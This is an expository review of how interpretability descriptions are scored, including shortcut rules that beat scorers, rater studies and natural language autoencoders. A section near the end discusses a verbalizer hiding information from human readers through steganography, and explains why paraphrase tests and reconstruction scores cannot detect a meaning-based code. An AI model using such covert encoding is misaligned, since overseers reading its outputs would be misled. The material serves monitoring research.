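Most of the items came from Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse dictionary features and their descriptions. The site stores the results of fuzzing tests, in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit a description. A typical test has 20 texts that activate the feature and 5 that don't. Chen took 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The site doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring code.

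That code treats activating and silent texts differently:

1. On an activating text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text.
2. It counts the tokens with any activation at all in each activating text, averages the counts and rounds up.
3. On every silent text, it marks that number of tokens.

Weak activations are too small to be marked in step 1 but still count in step 2, so silent texts usually end up with more marks than activating ones. Suppose the "stop" feature always has an activation of 8 on "stop" and 1 on the next word. Only "stop" reaches 30% of 8, so each activating text gets one mark. But two tokens are active, so each silent text gets two. Anyone can get a perfect score by answering "yes" to texts with one mark and "no" to texts with two, without knowing what the feature responds to.

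In the real tests, activating texts had 1.9 marks on average and silent texts had 3.6. Chen's rule answers "no" when a text has exactly the number of marks that the code puts on silent texts, and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

The comparison is a little unfair because Chen gave the rule the number of marks in the silent texts. A version without that information, which outputs "yes" for any text with fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the test, scored 0.905. Chen had chosen this version after seeing the data, and so tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 tests of features from a Gemma model, its lead was too uncertain to show that it was better.

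EleutherAI's current pipeline has a different flaw. It always marks the 25th token of a silent 32-token text. Answering "yes" whenever the 25th token is unmarked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.978 on items that Chen built with the same procedure.

### Where the strongest activation falls

Simulation scores can also be high when the simulator ignores the description. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 examples to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which therefore falls on the ninth (middle) token in 91.3% of activating texts. A simulator that always predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others had an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. Chen also tried Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, and it scored only 0.478 with the real descriptions on a smaller set of these features.

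Mixing top-activating texts with random ones creates another problem. A simulator can earn a fairly good score by knowing which texts are active, even if it has no idea which tokens are. Chen separates the two kinds of knowledge by splitting the correlation *r*:

*r* = *r*ᵥ √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + *r*ₜ η η̂

Here *r*ₜ is the correlation between the real and predicted averages of each text, and *r*ᵥ is the correlation between the real and predicted deviations from those averages. η is the score of a prediction that gives every token its text's true average activation, and η̂ is the corresponding value for the predicted activations. The left-hand term is the part of the score that comes from finding the right tokens within a text, and the right-hand term is the part that comes from telling texts apart.

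On 400 neurons from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL data, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. No real simulator knows the true averages, so η is a ceiling on what text-level knowledge alone could score. A total score of 0.160 is below that ceiling, so it can't establish any skill at picking out tokens. Jev scored 0.197 on the same neurons, and about three-quarters of its lead over GPT-4 came from telling texts apart.

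### Matched marks, random offsets and shuffled descriptions

The mark-count problem has a simple fix, which is to give each silent text the marks of an activating text. For any rule that uses only the marks,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + *TV*),

where *TV* is the largest difference between how often any set of mark patterns occurs on activating texts and on silent ones. If the patterns are equally common in both groups, *TV* is 0 and every such rule is reduced to guessing. When Chen rebuilt the GPT-2 tests this way, the counting rule fell from 0.969 to 0.499.

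The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001, so the model had not been counting marks, even though counting marks scored higher than the model did. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. This suggests that it relied partly on position, though those texts may also have been harder to judge.

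To remove the position cue from simulation, Chen cut new 64-token windows in which the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and added windows of random text. Predicting the middle token then scored 0.003. The model also needs its usual beginning-of-text token, without which recomputed activations had a typical correlation of only 0.08 with the stored ones.

Chen then scored each feature twice, once with its own description and once with another feature's, as a shuffled-description control. The texts, activations and scorer stay the same, so any difference in the score comes from the description. Jev averaged 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both were clearly using the descriptions.

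Flawed items are a greater worry when a scorer is trained on them. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on the centered GPT-2 windows, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. When trained with every description left blank, the same model scored 0.438, 83% as high. It had learned what activating tokens in such windows tend to look like and where they tend to appear.

A shuffled description is usually about something unrelated, so the control can't detect a description that is merely too broad. For example, "the word stop" scored 0.96 for the "stop" feature on detection with random silent texts, while a shuffled description such as "legal clauses" would score only about 0.5. Using the description of a very similar feature would be a harder test.

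### Wrong levels, possibly right rankings

Chen does not show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. A cue that raises every score by about the same amount leaves the order unchanged. On 49 features, Jev's scores on the centered windows had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new windows and 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token guess. By a criterion fixed before the analysis, these correlations did not show harm to the ranking.

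When Chen planted a position cue in half of the features, the criterion did not detect harm in any of 200 trials. This is weak reassurance, because the cue raised scores but barely changed their order, so there was little harm to detect. Nobody knows whether the criterion would detect a substantial change in order.

Scores also dropped for an unrelated reason, the length of the windows. Jev's average was 0.478 on the old windows and 0.331 on the new ones. In a separate experiment, shortening the windows raised scores by 0.084, and centering them made almost no difference.

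Chen could check only one published comparison between dictionaries, in which the larger of two Gemma dictionaries scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing. The counting rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger dictionary, so a scorer that counted marks would have narrowed this gap, not created it. Matching the marks changed Llama's gap by only 0.004, but that gap was in the opposite direction from the published one and not clearly different from zero, so this test didn't confirm the published order.

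### Scoring the same feature again

A score should also be about the same when someone repeats the evaluation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests this on dictionary features from the models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It varies the text collection, the sample of activating texts, the explainer model and the wording of the description, while keeping the scorer the same. It also compares three sparse autoencoder designs.

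Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The variance within a feature is how much its score changes from one evaluation to the next. If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance within a feature is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. The researchers count that as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. If the ICC is 0, knowing which feature was scored doesn't help predict the score. A low ICC can also mean that the features are about equally easy to describe, since the variance between them is then small.

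The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each choice. The table gives the percentages for Pythia, then Apertus. Each set adds up to about 100, so the percentages don't include differences between individual features.

| Test | Text collection | Sample of texts | Explainer | Wording | Dictionary design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
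| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The paper's prose gives slightly different figures for a few of these, such as 59% instead of 50% for the sample of texts in simulation on Pythia. With either set of figures, the dictionary design matters much less than the other choices combined, though many studies use these scores to compare dictionary designs.

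Each test has its own weakness:

- **Simulation** depends heavily on the sample of texts, with an ICC slightly below zero across five random samples. One feature received nearly identical descriptions from all five samples, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time.
- **Detection** was the most stable overall, but it is sensitive to the text collection, with an ICC of 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for Apertus.
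- **Fuzzing** changes when someone rewords the description without changing its meaning. Its ICC across paraphrases was about 0.25, while the other tests ranged from 0.65 to 0.93.
- **Purity**, the FADE measure of whether strong activations occur only on the described concept, depends mostly on which texts happen to be in the sample.

The simulation and fuzzing results may not apply to every version of those tests. The paper describes a simulation test with a prediction for every token, but the published prompt specifies one number per text, and fewer predictions make the score noisier. Fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged only 0.53 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so there was little real difference between features to measure.

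Averages can hide instability in individual features. On simulation, detection and purity scores, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A researcher who picks the top-scoring features for closer study may therefore be choosing almost at random.

As the researchers acknowledge, all of this concerns reliability (whether a score repeats) rather than validity (whether it measures the quality of the description). A scorer that ignored the description and counted marks would give the same score to every paraphrase of it. Chen points out that a cue present in every version of a test adds no variance, so a reliability study can't detect it.

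### Descriptions that change with the dataset

The text collection affects the description as well as the score, because explanations depend on which data researchers search for a unit's strongest activations. Chen cites *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) for this point.

Suppose an explainer is shown the "stop" feature only in music reviews, where "don't stop" and "won't stop" occur only in song titles. It might describe the feature as "song titles containing the word stop". If the scoring texts come from the same reviews, this description could predict the feature correctly every time, because the reviews contain no sentence like "The rain won't stop" to refute it.

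In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 258 of the sampled Pythia features were active somewhere in the Pile, a large mixed collection, but only 215 were active in Wikipedia. The other 43 could not be described using Wikipedia. Some differences in scores between collections may therefore be real, because a feature can be specific to one kind of text. This explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, a collection of web pages, because both contain general text. Yet the ten features with the highest simulation scores on each overlapped less than they would by chance.

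### Random networks and random dictionaries

A description can be accurate and still reveal nothing about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

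For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks have describable features because the text itself has structure. If an input *x* is a sum of a few directions, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is mostly zeros, multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but leaves the same few coefficients active, so a feature that responded to one word can still respond to it. To test the scoring, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred. This removed the link between words and activations, and the scores fell almost to chance.

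Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the network. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Descriptions of this dictionary's features averaged 0.88 in detection accuracy, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary. The descriptions included "terms related to measurements and quantities" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

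The directions in that version were not entirely random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length for training to change. Training could also set when each feature was active. In a stricter version, random weights largely determined when a feature was active, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The silent texts were chosen at random, which made the test easy.

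Neither team concludes that the descriptions are false or that sparse autoencoders don't work. Heap and colleagues accept that a dictionary for a random network may faithfully describe the simple structure that is there. A description that names the single word a feature responds to deserves its high score. But a high average score is not evidence that the dictionary has found something the network learned.

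Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not show. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models, most features continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

### Scoring without a description

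Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test whether a feature has a clear pattern without using a description of the feature. They show a person or a language model five short texts, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

The activating texts all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test also covers weak activations. The intruder text activates other features, and the researchers highlight about as many random tokens in it as are highlighted in the other texts. This should mostly prevent the number of highlights from revealing the intruder. Scattered highlights might still reveal it when the feature's real activations are on adjacent tokens.

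On 56 features from a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. Another method, which took less compute, used a small embedding model to check whether activating texts resembled each other. It mostly scored only slightly above chance.

Paulo and Belrose argue that people can understand a feature without being able to describe it, so a feature with no good description may still be interpretable. Their test also helps diagnose a low description score. If people can find the intruder, the feature has a pattern and the explainer probably missed it. If they can't, a better explainer may not help. But the test doesn't show whether any particular description is true, and features from a random network that respond to single words should pass it easily.

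### Controls to report beside a score

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if the scorer beats the best rule that ignores descriptions when given the real description, and fails to beat it when given a shuffled one. These conditions don't detect an unstable score, a random network or a description that is too broad, so a fuller set of controls would include the following.

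| Control | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled description | Score each unit with another unit's description | The score hardly falls |
| Description-free rule | Answer the same items using only positions, marks and order | The rule does as well as the scorer |
| Repeated samples | Score the same units on several random samples of texts | The ICC is below 0.5 |
| Another text collection | Score the description on texts unlike those used to write it | The score falls sharply |
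| Near misses | Include silent texts that closely resemble active ones | The score falls sharply |
| Random network or dictionary | Run the whole procedure on a randomized copy | The average score is about the same |

For simulation, Chen also recommends separately reporting how much of the score comes from finding the right tokens within a text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* adds that researchers should name the text collection and explainer model, and state how they chose the activating texts and how many samples they drew.

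Shuffling descriptions requires only a second round of scoring, so there is little reason to leave it out. The random controls take more compute because they require training new dictionaries. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU. That is a modest amount of compute for a study that introduces a new kind of dictionary, but the random controls are less necessary in a study that only describes the features of an existing one, because its claim is narrower.

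## Human raters

Most of the scorers described so far are language models, although the descriptions are meant for people. Researchers also ask people similar questions, usually crowd workers who earn a few cents per task. The answers depend heavily on which inputs the raters see.

### Writing, judging, predicting and choosing

Some raters write the descriptions themselves. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used people's descriptions to train MILAN, a model that describes neurons in image networks. For each of about 20,000 neurons, the researchers highlighted the active regions in the 15 images that activated it most strongly. Three people then each described what the regions had in common.

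The researchers also used these texts as reference answers, scoring new descriptions against them with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on networks left out of its training, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection's short labels. But a match only shows that a description resembles what someone wrote after seeing 15 images, and that person may have been wrong about the neuron. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) found the reference answers so noisy that the most generic description matched them best.

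In the most common task, a rater sees a description next to the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and says whether the description fits them.

Other raters predict which inputs activate a unit. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a version in which a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it least, then picks which of two new images also activates it strongly. Random guessing is right half the time. The task uses no description, so it measures whether the unit has a recognizable pattern, as Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test does.

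Raters can also choose between descriptions, as in Bills and colleagues' check on their simulation scores. Bai and colleagues tested Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) this way. DnD captions the images that most strongly activate a neuron, has GPT-3.5 summarize what the captions share, and generates new images to select the best summary. Raters picked DnD's description as the best more than twice as often as the strongest competing method's.

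### Why the strongest examples are not enough

A rater who sees only activating inputs can measure only recall, the share of those inputs that a description fits. Broadening a description never lowers this score. For the "stop" feature, "the word stop" has full recall, but so would "English text". More careful raters would not help, because the task does not include the texts that would refute "the word stop", which are those that contain the word but don't activate the feature.

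Showing raters only the strongest activations hides a second error. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to golden retrievers and weakly to other dogs. A rater who sees only golden retrievers will give "golden retrievers" full marks, even though it misses most of the images that activate the neuron. The rater would probably even prefer it to "dogs".

### Rating images from the whole range

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd study designed to estimate the correlation between a description and a neuron's activations over an entire dataset. Each rater sees a description and 15 images, and selects the images that contain the described concept. The researchers then compare these selections with the neuron's activations. Raters don't judge whether the description is true of the neuron, so the study avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements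 of faithfulness.

Labelling all 50,000 images for a single description would cost about $600, and a study of a few thousand neurons could cost $1 million. A small random sample is cheaper but would contain few examples of a rare concept. The researchers therefore chose images by importance sampling:

1. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates how likely each image is to show the concept.
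2. Images whose activation and estimated concept label are both far from average get a higher chance of selection, because they affect the correlation most.
3. The researchers mix these chances with uniform sampling, *q*(*x*) = 0.8 *q*ₛ(*x*) + 0.2 *p*(*x*), where *qₛ* comes from the second step and *p* gives every image the same chance.
4. Each selected image gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so an image that was ten times as likely to be picked counts one-tenth as much.

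The uniform part of the sampling caps each image's weight at 5. This sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

Raters also made mistakes about 23% of the time in this study. If a concept appears in 1% of images and three raters err independently at that rate, their majority vote will wrongly label about 13% of the remaining images as containing the concept. Among all images given that label, the wrong ones would outnumber the correct ones by about 15 to 1.

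Oikarinen and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the concept is present. They start from a prior probability and update it with each vote:

odds after voting = prior odds × (0.77 / 0.23)^(yes votes − no votes)

With a prior of 5%, two "yes" votes and one "no" give a probability of only 15%, and three "yes" votes give 66%. The main version of the method uses SigLIP to estimate a separate prior for each image. If that estimate is 50%, the same two-to-one vote gives 77%.

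The researchers validated both techniques in a simulation and in a crowd study of ten neurons, with 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image. They used ImageNet's labels as the correct answers. Together, the techniques reduced the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 40. However, the researchers chose fairly unambiguous classes for the crowd study, and many free-text descriptions are harder to apply.

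### Low scores for every method

The main study covered 100 neurons from a late layer of each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Five methods each described every neuron, giving 1,000 descriptions. CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Linear Explanations choose from a fixed list of concepts, while DnD and MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron, write free text. Three people rated each of 180 images per description, and the total cost was $2,160. The table gives average correlations over both networks.

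| Method | Kind of description | SigLIP prior | Fixed 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | fixed list | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | fixed list | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | fixed list | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | free text | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| DnD | free text | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Even the best result, about 0.2, corresponds to less than 5% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Without the SigLIP prior, the score for Linear Explanations falls by almost half, and its lead over CLIP-Dissect is no longer statistically significant on either network. The prior may have favored Linear Explanations, because the version in the study also used SigLIP to choose its concepts.

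Poor descriptions and hard-to-describe neurons probably both contributed to the low scores. One ResNet neuron responded to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could describe it. By contrast, a neuron in the other network seemed to respond only to Alpine ibex and other mountain goats, and its correlation was above 0.5. Limiting each description to one concept also lowered scores. In an automated test on ResNet-50, letting Linear Explanations combine several concepts raised its score from 0.24 to 0.38.

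Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the language-model methods did not beat the simpler ones. DnD and MAIA focus on a neuron's strongest activations, so their descriptions are often too specific for the rest of its range. Linear Explanations was the only method in the study designed to fit the whole range. The language-model descriptions also varied more in quality. MAIA produced the best description of one neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but only "Undetermined Selectivity" for others.

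The study did not test these explanations separately. It also used models that are old by current standards, GPT-4o for MAIA and Llama 3.1 8B for DnD. A stronger model might write more consistent descriptions, but it would still miss weaker activations if it were given only the strongest ones. The researchers think these methods might do better on dictionary features, which tend to have fewer unrelated triggers.

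### Neurons compared with dictionary elements

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find a pattern more easily in dictionary elements than in neurons. Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people for three online experiments and analyzed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks. Bricken and colleagues had earlier compared neurons and features in a language model, with a single author rating 162 of them.

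Each person did the prediction task with two new images and saw either neurons or dictionary elements. For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most strongly and learned a dictionary of ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest. They learned the dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorization, which, like a sparse autoencoder, rewrites activations as sums of dictionary entries, but allows no negative numbers.

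In the first experiment, participants could choose the correct image without identifying the pattern. For example, if the strongly activating images showed buildings and the weakly activating ones showed monkeys, a participant could choose the new image without a monkey. In the other two experiments, the researchers therefore picked weakly activating images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones.

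| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, original contrast images | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with dictionary elements than with neurons in all three experiments. The difference was statistically significant each time and was larger in deeper layers. ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally interpretable when people saw neurons, but ResNet50 was more interpretable when they saw dictionary elements.

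These results are weak evidence about descriptions, since nobody read or wrote one. The strongly activating examples came from each unit's top 150 images, so a unit could do well and still respond to unrelated things at weaker activations. Colin and colleagues add that matching the categories only partly solved the problem, and that they did not test dictionaries learned from a layer's activations on all kinds of images.

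A later control experiment shows how well people can score by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the pattern. Guessing would give 50%, but participants scored 60% on ResNet-50 and 53% on ViT-B32. ResNet-50 had appeared more interpretable in an earlier study, where it scored 83% and ViT-B32 scored 80%. After subtracting the new baselines, ViT-B32 leads with 27 points to ResNet-50's 23.

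### Do raters reward fluency?

People's confidence that they understand a feature can be a poor guide to whether they do. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants also described dictionary features of six vision models in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used the image-and-text model CLIP to score each description by its similarity to the most active regions of the feature's nine strongest images. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, averaging 3.68, but their descriptions of those features scored second lowest. These are averages for only six models, so they don't show whether more confident participants were more often wrong.

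Raters may prefer a fluent description to a true one, but none of these studies tested this by deliberately pairing a fluent false description with a clumsy true one for the same unit. The results for DnD fit this possibility, since raters strongly preferred its descriptions in Bai and colleagues' study, but it finished behind CLIP-Dissect when Oikarinen and colleagues measured correlation. However, the two studies differed in the task, the layers and the language model DnD used. Bias against DnD is unlikely to explain its lower ranking, because three of its creators also worked on the later study.

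An explanation's fluency should influence the result less when raters label images one at a time. But this method may create another bias. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers without specialist knowledge may favor simple descriptions over complex ones.

### Agreement between people and model scorers

Human ratings are an imperfect standard for judging model scorers, because people often disagree. In the main crowd study, agreement beyond chance was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the validation study it was 0.40 among crowd workers but 0.77 among three of the researchers, so much of the disagreement probably came from careless or inexperienced raters. Some came from descriptions that can't be checked against an image, such as "Undetermined Selectivity".

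Even so, people and models often produce similar rankings, as people and Claude did on Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test. On ViT-B-16, SigLIP alone ranked the five description methods in the same order as the crowd study.

This agreement is partly built in, because SigLIP also supplied the prior for the human ratings. With the fixed prior, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect still came first and second on both networks, but the order of the other three changed. The evidence therefore supports using SigLIP to find the best methods more than to rank close competitors. Agreement also doesn't show that either ranking is right, since people and models can make the same mistake when both are given only the strongest examples.

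### What people can still judge

For small budgets, automated scoring may be the better choice. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description used without SigLIP. Above roughly 1,000 ratings, human ratings alone were the most accurate, so people contributed information that SigLIP lacked. In a simulation with ResNet-50 neurons, SigLIP's accuracy was close to chance on the concepts for about a tenth of the neurons. A more capable model might close much of this gap, but the study did not test one as a scorer.

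Only people can show whether a description is useful to people. They can also show that they understand a feature without describing it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. On a scale where random clicking scores 50, the median score was 86 for the most interpretable model and 71 for DINOv2. Features that require specialist knowledge, such as patterns in medical scans, would need specialist raters.

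## Scoring by reconstruction

Activation descriptions have no record of activating texts to check against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score them by how closely a natural language autoencoder reconstructs the activation from the description. They use the same score to train the autoencoder.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The autoencoder starts as two copies of the target model, the language model being studied. One copy becomes the verbalizer, which writes the description, and the other becomes the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation. For the main tests on Claude models, the activations came from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The researchers scaled each activation to length 1, so only its direction mattered.

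The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace this token's usual vector with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets without access to the passage that produced the activation.

The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the model that ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt. The researchers estimate the original activation by multiplying the reconstructor's activation at the last token by a learned matrix and adding a learned vector.

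Two untrained copies don't work because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training, which they call a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude Opus 4.5 was given only the passage, so its summaries were guesses about the activation. The researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

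### Training on reconstruction error

The main stage of training uses no summaries. Each step has three parts:

1. Take a batch of activations and have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each.
2. Have the reconstructor estimate the activation from each description, then adjust the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to the originals.
3. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that led to close estimates.

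If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's estimate, the loss is the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation *h̄*:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

If guessing the mean gives an average squared distance of 0.50 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

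Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Besides adding the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty from the verbalizer's reward:

β · *D*ₖₗ(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the warm start)

*D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the text fluent by holding it close to the style of the Claude summaries, but it does not make the text any more likely to be true.

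The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each equal gain took several times as much training as the last. For Gemma-3-27B, the FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

### Tests with known answers

In some settings, researchers can predict part of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five such settings to check whether descriptions became more informative during training. Their tests include:

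- classifying the passage that the model was reading
- picking the true continuation of a passage from several candidates
- inferring traits of a user, such as gender or occupation
- reporting whether a mark beside one option in a series of multiple-choice questions indicates the correct answer
- explaining why a model answered a risky request as it did, for example out of ethical concern.

Scores on all five tests improved during training for three Claude models, though some gains were small. Claude Opus 4.6's classification score rose only from 83% to 86%. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Claude autoencoders scored about 78 to 86% on classification and 93 to 98% on choosing the continuation.

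These results show that the descriptions contain information about the context, but not that reading activations is the best way to get it, because a language model given the full passage would probably do well on every test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point this out and use the tests only to compare autoencoders, especially at different stages of training. A higher FVE doesn't guarantee a more informative description. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tests, although differences between the target models make the comparison hard to interpret.

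Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a clearer separation between reconstruction and other test scores within single training runs. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tracked a different set of tests over 500 steps. Every score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at naming a technique behind a math answer and at indicating when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

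### Looking for hidden codes

The verbalizer could also pass information to the reconstructor in a hidden code (steganography). For example, the order of the snippets or odd word choices might carry information that the reconstructor could decode but a human reader would miss. To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded descriptions without changing their meaning and measured how much the FVE fell.

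Paraphrasing the description, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French each caused only a small drop in the reconstruction score, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting the description for coherence or shortening it to two or three sentences caused a large drop. But these changes removed information, so the large drop is not clear evidence of a code. The coherence rewrite removed contradictory claims, at least some of which must have been false, so false claims may have been helping the reconstruction.

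The verbalizer could also inflate its score by copying the passage. Its descriptions sometimes quote the passage, but they are limited to under 500 tokens and the training passages were longer, so it could not reproduce a whole passage.

Paraphrasing and translation can't rule out a code based on what the words mean. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Monday" whenever the activation represents Tuesday, and the reconstructor has learned to reverse the swap. A French translation would say "lundi", which could work just as well. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. Let σ be any consistent relabelling of texts that can be undone. If the verbalizer writes σ(*z*) instead of *z* and the reconstructor first undoes the change, then

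AR(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = AR(*z*).

Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads σ(*z*) as ordinary English gets different claims. So no reconstruction score can show that the words have their usual meanings.

The warm start and the penalty make a complete private language unlikely, but the two models could still develop some private conventions. Denamganaï tested two of Anthropic's released autoencoders for these with a reconstructor from another model family that had never trained with the verbalizer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor recovered at least as much from the descriptions as the original one. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better in some comparisons, which suggests that the descriptions rely partly on private conventions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies a similar comparison to individual claims by reversing a claim and measuring how much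 worse each reconstructor does.

### Training on false summaries

A description can be almost entirely false and still allow a good reconstruction. In an experiment that Denamganaï and Lek et al. both cite, researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. One had an ordinary warm start. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the finished autoencoders' statements about 1,000 new passages. In this experiment, "plausible" meant true of the passage.

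| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder trained on false summaries made statements that were 99.3% implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary autoencoder. The ordinary one's statements were also mostly implausible (92.4%), and it had become less truthful during reinforcement learning.

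The false descriptions may have worked because they still contained a few useful facts. Even when told to say only false things, Claude almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and the snippet about that word seems to matter most for reconstruction. An autoencoder warm-started on only this last snippet reached an FVE of 0.67.

False statements can also be useful if they are wrong in a consistent way. One description identified a passage about exercise equipment as a book on designing exercise programs. The passage was not about a book, but the word "exercise" still helped the reconstructor.

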